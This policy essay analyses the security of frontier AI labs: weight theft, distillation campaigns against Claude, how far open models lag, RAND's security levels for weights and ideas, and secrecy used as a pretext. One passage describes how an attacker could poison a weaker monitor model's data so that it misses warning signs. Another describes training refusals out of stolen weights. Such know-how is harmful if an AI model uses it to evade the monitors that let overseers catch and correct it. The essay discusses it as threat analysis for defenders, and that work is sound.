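Some people think that these costs would be wasted because a leading state would get the weights anyway. Brundage calls them "security doomers" and takes their case seriously. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's heavily guarded Natanz uranium plant with Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. An AI lab is in one respect harder to protect than a uranium plant, because its staff constantly change the system and many of them need to use it.

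Brundage argues that labs should concentrate on protecting the weights and accept that they will lose many of their ideas. Because the weight file is large and few people need direct access to it, as RAND noted, a lab could keep the weights in something like a vault. Companies already do this with the private keys behind secure internet connections, which billions of people rely on every day. A lab also only has to make stealing a model cost more than building one.

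The comparison with private keys is helpful, but it makes model weights seem easier to protect than they are. A key is tiny, and a simple, specialised device can hold it and do the few calculations that use it. A large model has to run on many powerful chips, connected by fast cables and complicated software that engineers update often, so the secured area has to include most of a data centre. An employee could also carry the weights out despite their size, because two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief who accepts a small loss of quality can compress them further. This is why the SL5 draft requires guards and rules against working alone as well as limits on the network.

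The goal of making theft more expensive than training also gets harder to judge as models improve. If a training run costs $2 billion, a state that wanted the same model would save money even if stealing it cost $1 billion. A state without enough advanced chips might be unable to build the model at any price. Karnofsky's point that difficult operations often fail is a reason to think the lab is safer. Brundage is right that nobody has shown weight security to be impossible, but that doesn't mean a lab can achieve it soon, or without slowing its work.

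### What partial security achieves

Better security can be useful even if the strongest states can still get through, because each improvement reduces the number of groups that can steal a model. A leading intelligence service that stole one would probably try to keep it to itself or share it only with allies, because its government also fears terrorists. The model would be much more likely to spread if a weaker state or criminal gang could steal it. Anyone worried about how many people have a dangerous model should therefore want labs to move from SL3 to SL4, even if SL5 is out of reach. This depends on the strongest states guarding what they steal, and they have lost secrets of their own before.

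Partial security does less against sabotage. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because the attacker wants to get something in. A lab can release short answers while keeping the weights inside, but training a modern model requires bringing in enormous amounts of outside data, which an attacker may have poisoned.

The attacker might also target the safeguards. If a lab doesn't fully trust its strongest model and uses a weaker one to monitor it, the attacker could poison the weaker model's training data so that it misses a particular warning sign, without tampering with the stronger model. If the lab does trust its strongest model, it may monitor that model less closely, so changing the model's behaviour could be enough. Either attack could be easier than smuggling out terabytes of weights. A rival state would usually prefer to have the model, but it may settle for sabotage if better security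 makes theft too difficult.

Ordinary security gives some protection against sabotage. Signed code, fewer privileged accounts and two-person approval all make it harder to alter a model from inside. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one rare and harmless error. Checking outputs against the weights would detect a swapped model but not a backdoor learned in training, because the outputs would still come from the right weights.

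## How much harm does a theft add if rivals can copy or catch up anyway?

Preventing a theft does little good if the thief could soon build a similar model without stealing anything. Rivals can do their own research or train a model on the answers that a leading lab's model gives its customers. If either method produces nearly the same model within months, a lab that secures itself against state hackers only delays its rivals by those months.

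The objection is about a theft's counterfactual harm, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, discusses a similar idea for openly released models, called marginal risk, and warns that it is often hard to agree on a baseline. For theft, the baseline depends on how much rivals can copy as customers and how far behind they are.

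### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Labs often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. To distil somebody else's model, a developer writes thousands of prompts that call for an ability it wants, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, keeps the good answers and trains the student to imitate them. The teacher can also generate practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error.

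Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of doing this to Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer, which gives the model being trained worked examples to learn from. Labs can make this harder by hiding a model's own reasoning. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

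A larger campaign followed. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 a day.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that DeepSeek has targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it got through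 distillation. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The agencies also call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models, which may be too strong. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, while a large model learns from trillions in its initial training. The copier still has to do that initial training, which takes skill and a lot of computing power. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and this is where distilled answers are most useful. A fairly small amount of copied data could therefore make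 a big difference.

Nobody seems to have measured how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends on distillation "in significant part", and that this progress is not evidence that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has a stake in the answer.

Distillation copies only the behaviour that the prompts bring out, not the teacher's weights, so the student may miss abilities that the prompts don't cover. It also can't learn much about subjects the teacher refuses to answer questions about. Above all, the copier needs access to the teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals can start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale, but they can't distil a model that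 only the lab's staff can use.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Open-weight models give the best public evidence of how quickly others catch up, because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

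The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models. On CAISI's tests, which included some that are not public, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in a well-known public programming test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

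Distillation would produce this pattern if it mostly passed on skills at familiar kinds of task, but so would training a model towards well-known tests. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in April that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CAISI's results suggest that the match is less close than it appears.

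Several other groups have estimated the lag. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its own general index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimate the lag only for hacking ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
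|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability, best open model | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks, two open models | 4 and 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

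The objection is right that others usually match a released model within three to eight months, but a short average lag can hide a large gap in one dangerous ability. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

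These estimates also cover only models that closed labs have released. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief inside a lab might find a model much more than three months ahead. A rival may have better private models too, which would narrow the gap. The open models already include whatever their makers gained from distillation, so the lag would probably be longer if labs could stop it.

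### What theft adds to copying

A thief gains most by stealing a model that outsiders can't use at all. Rivals can't train on that model's outputs, so copying helps them only indirectly, through the lab's weaker models. Anthropic told the senators that distilling its models would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of concerns about hacking. That is plausible, since models from the same lab have a lot in common, but a rival that distilled a weaker model would still have to close the remaining gap without the stronger model's outputs.

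Even when customers can already use a model, stealing it yields more than distilling it, because the thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation. The stolen model includes knowledge that the lab's filters normally keep from customers. A distiller who asks a well-guarded model how to make a nerve agent will get a refusal, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away and then ask.

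Theft and distillation differ less than they seem to in how much they weaken safeguards. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack most of the original model's protections, because the copier has no reason to reproduce them. A rival that distils a model and publishes the result can therefore spread its abilities with few safeguards, without breaking into the lab's systems.

Stolen weights also make distillation easier. A customer pays for every answer and sees only the text, while a thief can generate as many answers as its computers allow and see the probability the model assigned to each possible word. A new model learns more from those probabilities than from the chosen words alone. If the stolen model is too big or runs badly on the thief's chips, the thief can use it to train a smaller one that runs well on them.

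Finally, a thief with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on the company it stole from. According to The Next Web, the three American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected will also get worse answers. Altered answers are a nuisance for a firm that wants training data, but they would be far more serious for an army that used an American model to plan operations. With a stolen copy in its own data centre, the army wouldn't have to worry that the company was watching it, feeding it bad answers or about to cut it off.

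### Computing power limits the thief

A large stolen model needs a lot of memory even to answer one question. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing them would take 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many chips. But the thief would need large data centres to give the model to millions of people or run thousands of copies as researchers, and could need even more computing power to train a better version.

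China's leading labs are already short of chips. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 handles only text because DeepSeek lacked computing power and cash. If DeepSeek struggled to find enough chips for its own model, a Chinese lab running a stolen American model would have to compete for the same chips.

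But the shortage also makes theft more tempting. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that Chinese companies know they lack the capital markets, talent and chips to compete directly with American developers. Stealing the weights would save such a company the whole training run, while distillation would save only part of it. Anthropic notes that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so chip restrictions hinder companies that distill models as well as those that steal them.

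### A worked example

A simple formula combines these points. Let G be the number of months by which the stolen model leads the thief's best model. Let d be the share of that lead that copying would close anyway, and c the thief's usable share of the computing power it needs. Then:

gain from the theft = (1 − d) × G × c

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a thief steals a model that is already on sale, with G = 8, d = 0.5 and c = 0.5. The gain is 0.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 2 months. Now suppose the thief steals an unreleased model with G = 12. Nobody outside the lab can copy it, so d = 0, and with the same computing power the gain is 12 × 0.5 = 6 months. The gain from the second theft is three times as large, although G is only 50% larger.

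If G is Raschka's lag of about three months and d and c keep the same values, stealing a released model gains less than a month. That lag already reflects past distillation, so d should include only future copying.

In this example, chip restrictions that halve the thief's usable computing power lower c from 0.5 to 0.25, but they also make distillation harder. If d falls to 0.25 as well, the gain from stealing the released model is 0.75 × 8 × 0.25 = 1.5 months, only a quarter less than before. Theft adds more when distillation is harder, so a lab that gets better at blocking distillation also increases the gain from stealing its weights.

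The formula is crude. A thief with half the computing power it wants would use it for the most valuable jobs first, and so might get more than half the benefit. A thief without enough memory to load the model would get nothing unless it could compress the model. The formula also gives its result in months, and the harm someone can do in that time varies enormously.

Still, the example suggests that a lab with limited money and patience should put its strongest protection around models it hasn't released, and can relax the protection of an old model once open ones have caught up. If a lab never keeps a model private for long, security strong enough to stop a state prevents much less harm.

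If rivals can copy a model or catch up anyway, better security does less good, perhaps too little to justify the slower research that SL5 would require. That alone doesn't show that security does harm, and it weakens some arguments against security, since protecting the weights wouldn't then give a lab a long lead.

### If models speed up AI research

Bengio and colleagues think progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems start speeding up AI research. A stolen model would then be valuable mainly because it could do the work of building its own successors. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of theft most.

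Suppose, again only as an illustration, that such a model triples the research speed of a lab with all the computing power it needs. A thief with half of that computing power might get half of the extra speed and work twice as fast as before. In six months it would do research that would otherwise have taken a year, a gain of six months. A thief with a tenth of the computing power would work 1.2 times as fast and gain just over a month in the same period.

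In those six months, the victim would do as much research as took 18 months at the old pace. A rival without the model would do six months' worth, and so fall another 12 months behind. A thief with half the computing power would fall only six months further behind. The stolen model would go out of date faster than stolen models do now, but the thief would still be much better off with it than without it.

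Distillation would be less of a substitute for theft in this situation. A lab might use its best AI researcher internally for months before selling access to it, or never sell access. During that time d would be close to zero, while every month of G would represent more progress than a month does today. The objection is therefore weakest in the scenario that worries many supporters of SL5. It is stronger if AI can't speed up research much, or if chip supply limits experiments.

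### Who the thief is

A rival firm gains least from stealing a model that is already on sale. It can distil the model instead, with less legal risk, and the result will suit its own chips and software. It would also have trouble selling a stolen model openly, because the victim might recognise it. An unreleased model would be more useful, especially if the firm could use it privately to train its own model.

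A leading state has the money and computing power to use a stolen model widely, and it could give the model to a national company that would otherwise be months behind. A smaller state may have no good model of its own, but it can download the best open-weight model, so its G need not be enormous. It gains mainly from what the stolen model can do that open models can't yet.

Criminals and terrorists usually can't afford to train a student model themselves, but they can use the ones that other developers train and publish. In some areas these free models are already very capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet sent to users. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points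 below one of the company's best closed models on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On evidence like this, stealing the closed model would add little to those particular risks.

The Kimi K3 results show that this isn't true of every dangerous ability. Months are also a poor measure of what terrorists gain from a theft, since a few months with a model that can do something no open model can might be enough for one attack. Terrorists don't need a national supply of chips, so c could be close to 1 for a single project. Hardware also gives less protection over time. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

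Even a lag of four to seven months can help defenders if they use it to fix software or prepare for an attack. A theft takes that time away, perhaps without anyone knowing. How much time defenders lose depends partly on what the developers of open models do. If those developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or found safeguards that users couldn't remove, criminals would lose their free alternative and the theft of a closed model would do much more harm.

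## Can ideas be protected, and does security become an excuse for closing research?

A lab can protect its model weights better than its ideas, and protecting ideas interferes more with research. A rival may come up with the same idea independently. Protecting ideas also means restricting what researchers publish, so critics suspect that labs will use security to justify secrecy that mainly helps their business.

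### Small, scattered and often rediscovered

Some ideas are fairly easy to keep secret. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is too long to pass on in conversation, and a subtle training trick may leave no sign in the finished model. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Many of the best ideas are short and useful to several teams, so many people have to know them.

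Whether an idea stays secret depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows an idea has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If 200 people know it, it has about a 37% chance of staying inside the lab for the year. If only 20 know it, the chance is about 90%. The 0.5% figure is invented, but the difference between the two cases shows why RAND's advice on protecting ideas relies so heavily on dividing staff into compartments.

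Ideas are worth protecting because they can substitute for computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. A company that stole a year's worth of a leading lab's improvements might therefore gain as much as it would by tripling its data centres, though less if it had already found some of the same improvements itself.

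How long an idea stays exclusive depends partly on whether rivals know it works. Suppose five rival teams each have a 5% chance per month of finding it independently. The chance that none of them finds it within six months is about 21%. Now suppose the lab releases a product that reveals roughly what the idea achieves, and each team's monthly chance rises to 15%. The chance that none of them finds it within six months then falls below 1%, even if the lab's security is perfect.

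### RAND's five levels for ideas

RAND's 2026 framework extends its security scale for model weights to ideas, with insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which attackers could use each route to a lab's ideas, and which defences would stop them. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into scores and used these to adjust levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

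The framework covers 44 routes of attack, 38 of which RAND's report on weights had already listed. Most of the six new ones involve people seeing or hearing something, such as a spy reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder or getting an employee to talk at a conference. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and careless former employees.

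| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of measures for ideas |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices, private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted devices, informal need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
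| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, travel rules, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Separate shielded buildings, vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Each level adds to the ones below it and assumes the weights are suitably protected. A lab can aim for different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the ideas.

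Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary data specialist, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data mixes. At ISL3, someone on that team writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. At ISL4, two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and it reaches her on a physical storage device.

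A spy who recruited Dr. Chen would learn very little about the recipe, because Chen never sees it. For the same reason, Chen couldn't catch a flaw in the recipe that a data specialist would spot.

The framework presents its lower levels as fairly achievable. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow, and ISL3 is similar to what defence contractors do. Above that, restrictions would change how researchers work, travel and talk to each other, and a lab might need government help. Even then, completely isolating ideas may be impossible. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive and necessary against strong attackers, but they did not agree on whether a particular lab's ideas were worth the expense.

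RAND lists one participant with expertise in AI research, one with expertise in AI safety, and nearly all the rest with some kind of security expertise. The framework is therefore probably a better guide to what spies can do than to how much the defences would slow research. It takes no position on which ideas a lab should protect, and RAND calls it "highly contested" whether the world is better off when general improvements in AI spread.

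### How reasoning models spread

The spread of reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 shows how quickly rivals can find an idea once they know it works. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, on September 12, 2024. It didn't publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But it revealed that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and with more time to think about each question.

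DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, and Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of the year. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The central idea was simply to give the model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right. This raised an experimental version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

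Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is good evidence of rediscovery, because OpenAI had more reason to play down a competitor's originality than to confirm it. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so rediscovery may not be the whole explanation. But o1 didn't show its raw reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied that reasoning from ordinary answers.

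Secrecy seems to have worked better before the launch. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which later reporting connected to o1. No rival released a comparable model in the nearly ten months before o1 came out. Once OpenAI announced o1, everyone knew the approach was worth the money. Better security could have protected the details, but OpenAI could have kept that fact secret only by not launching o1 or by revealing much less about it.

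Some details were still valuable. The R1 paper describes two techniques that many outsiders had guessed were behind o1, and reports that neither worked well for DeepSeek. A thief inside OpenAI might have learned which approaches to skip. DeepSeek published its failures, so other developers could avoid repeating them.

One case can't show how long ideas usually stay secret. Researchers had already published many of the ingredients of reasoning models, so this idea may have been unusually easy to rediscover. There is also a selection effect, since a secret that a lab has kept for five years wouldn't appear in any public history.

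### The argument that security is a pretext

A company that publishes less keeps its methods from competitors, its failed safety tests from customers, and its training data from copyright holders. Giving these reasons openly might annoy regulators and the company's own researchers, who usually want credit for their work. Security is a more respectable reason, and often a true one. But a company can also cite it to withhold more than security requires, and outsiders can't easily tell, because they would have to see the withheld information to judge whether it was dangerous.

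Publication reviews meant to stop leaks make it easier for security to become an excuse for closing research, even when nobody is lying. A manager who has both a commercial and a security reason to stop a paper may sincerely believe that the security reason is decisive.

Companies don't usually need an excuse for secrecy, which weakens the argument. Drug makers and car makers keep trade secrets without claiming to protect the public. An excuse is useful mainly when somebody expects disclosure, such as a legislature, a scientific community with a tradition of openness, or staff who joined on the promise that they could publish. AI labs face pressure from all three, and more of it than most companies do.

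### What labs have withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, data or training method. OpenAI was open about having a commercial motive. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become so. OpenAI did publish a long account of the dangers it had tested for, so it withheld mostly information that would have helped a competitor build a similar model.

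Google DeepMind's motives seem to have been commercial too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had added layers of approval for publishing research and a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. A current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini look worse than its rivals, especially GPT-4. A person close to the company replied that DeepMind routinely published work on security flaws after giving the affected companies time to fix them.

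A six-month embargo is a moderate way to protect an idea that others may soon find. Blocking an unflattering comparison, if the employee's account is right, protects only the company's reputation. But both cases are better evidence that labs close research for commercial reasons than that they use security as a cover, because the commercial reasons were hardly hidden.

The wider trend is similar. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes in the 2025 edition, which revised many of the questions and added companies that disclose little. But Meta's score also fell, from 60 to 31, and fear of theft doesn't explain that very well, because anyone could already download the weights of its Llama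 4 models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry: how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Bommasani has also led the index, so the two aren't independent findings. A precise description of a lab's defences could help a thief, and details of its data could help a competitor. But it's hard to see how figures on who uses a model and what goes wrong would help anyone steal it.

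Hidden reasoning is a harder case. When OpenAI launched o1, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. Another was safety, because it wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it hadn't trained to look acceptable to users. *s1* (2025) soon showed how useful visible reasoning is to someone copying a model. A group mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington gave an open model much stronger reasoning by training it for 26 minutes on 16 chips, using 1,000 worked examples from a Google model that displayed its reasoning. Google later replaced the raw reasoning shown in its Gemini models with summaries.

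Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder, although attackers may find ways around it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in OpenAI's systems let researchers move reasoning between models. Hiding the reasoning also deprives users and outside researchers of a useful way to check how a model reached an answer. A lab could reduce that loss by showing the full reasoning to vetted researchers, who would need far fewer examples than a company would need to distil the model.

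### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A much stronger case for withholding research came on December 5, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

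The methods would be useful to an attacker, and organisations can't replace their encryption quickly. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. The reason for withholding the methods will weaken as other organisations do the same.

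Anthropic had also published research when doing so was less dangerous. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. A company that withheld research merely to keep it from competitors would have had a reason to hide these methods too.

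Keeping quiet caused problems even in this case. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) describes about ten days of rumours after Anthropic privately shared some other findings, about the mathematics of lattices. Knodel still thinks that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time of the joint statement.

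The decision to withhold the discovery dates is harder to assess. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates. An attacker might get a hint from the dates about how hard the weaknesses were to find. The dates might also show which company found them first, or that one of the companies waited to report them.

Two labs found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well find them too. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. That is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't require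 anyone to publish a working attack before people can defend against it.

Outsiders can sometimes check a secret discovery. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, in connection with the July attacks, that a complete break is easy to verify because the discoverer can send the code and anyone can see whether it recovers secret keys. The discoverer could also demonstrate the break without sharing the code, by finding the private key that matches a public key supplied by a sceptic. Attacks that only make a cipher somewhat easier to break usually need experts to examine the argument itself.

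In this case, governments checked the discovery. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid, The Record reported in December. This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger. But intelligence agencies also break codes, so they have their own reasons to keep weaknesses secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likens the US National Security Agency's involvement to "a secret regulatory regime".

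### What closed research costs safety

Outsiders find flaws that a lab has missed or would prefer not to discuss. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the big labs, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They published their data and method. Other researchers reproduced the effect in small open models, and OpenAI later found patterns inside its own models that seemed to cause it. If Betley's group had worked under ISL4 rules, OpenAI and the other researchers might have learned about the problem much later.

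Some outside research, including interpretability work, needs the weights themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that open weights also let independent researchers compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Betley's group retrained GPT-4o without holding its weights, through a service OpenAI offered customers on its own servers. Labs can support outside research this way without giving up the weights.

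Publication can also help developers who care little about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Critics have argued that it sped up commercial AI, while Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has defended the work. Techniques applied after initial training are a particular worry because they tend to be cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, get more out of models that are already public. If a lab published such a technique, anyone with a suitable open-weight model could use it to improve their copy, including criminals.

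Careless developers most need freely available safety methods. A lab that keeps a good method to itself makes only its own models safer. Whether to publish a result therefore depends largely on whether it mainly improves safety or capability, which researchers often can't tell in advance. People who expect the next large advance to cause a catastrophe will want to withhold more of the uncertain results than people who expect gradual progress.

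A lab can often warn others about a safety problem without revealing its secret methods. For example, if it finds that one of its secret training methods makes models deceptive, it can try to reproduce the problem in an open model with a well-known method, and publish that result so other developers learn what to look for. This fails when the problem appears only in the strongest models, which is also when outsiders most need to know about it.

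### Telling protection from pretext

Outsiders can't know why a manager withholds a fact, but they can ask whether it would help a thief or attacker, and whether someone independent could see it without much danger.

| Withheld fact | Would it help a thief or attacker? | Could someone independent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's architecture and training method | Yes, especially a rival developer | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement |
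| A comparison that makes a lab's model look bad | Usually not | Yes, and outsiders can often run their own |
| How people use a model and what harm results | Hardly | Yes, once the lab removes personal details |
| A model's raw reasoning | Yes, it makes distillation cheaper | Yes, in limited amounts |
| How to break widely used encryption | Yes, seriously | Yes, but very few people |
| When a lab discovered a weakness | Perhaps slightly | Yes |

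If a lab won't show any independent party a fact that would hardly help a thief, that is a strong sign that security is a pretext. A lab with a real security concern should usually be willing to let a trusted outsider see the information, although redactions can still keep important details from readers of the outsider's report. The lab should also be able to say what would end the secrecy, such as a date, a software fix or a rival's publication of the same idea. GPT-4's training details may have been sensitive in 2023, but they can't matter much to a thief now.

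Another way to judge a lab's security explanation is to look at what else it does to protect the idea. RAND's framework places formal compartments and a ban on personal devices at ISL3, and review of publications first appears at ISL4. If a lab blocks papers for fear of foreign spies but lets hundreds of employees read the same results on their own phones, it has chosen the restriction that also suits it commercially. This isn't proof of bad faith, because a published paper reaches everyone, including groups that could never get inside the lab, and blocking it costs much less than building compartments. But if the lab never adopts the other measures, its explanation becomes hard to believe.

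A lab could avoid much of the dispute by following Brundage's advice to concentrate on the weights. It could aim to protect its weights at SL4 or higher and its ideas at ISL3, which would leave most publication decisions to its researchers. Foreign intelligence services would get more of its ideas, but rivals might have found many of them within months anyway. The compromise looks worse to someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon, because a few months' exclusive use of a good idea could then be worth as much as several years' use is now.

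## Does security buy time for caution or give more reason to race?

A lab that prevents theft keeps more of its lead, and could use the time to make its models safer. But if rivals can't catch up by stealing, winning the AI race is more valuable and losing it is worse, so everyone has more reason to race. Supporters of lab security usually emphasise the first effect, while a few critics emphasise the second.

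### Time for the leader

The argument for time goes like this:

1. The leading lab is some months ahead of its closest rival.
2. A rival that steals the leader's best model makes up most of those months at once.
3. If the leader then pauses to study its model, the rival can carry on from the stolen copy and overtake it.
4. A leader that expects this won't dare to pause.
5. A leader whose model is safe from theft can pause for nearly as long as its lead lasts and still finish first.

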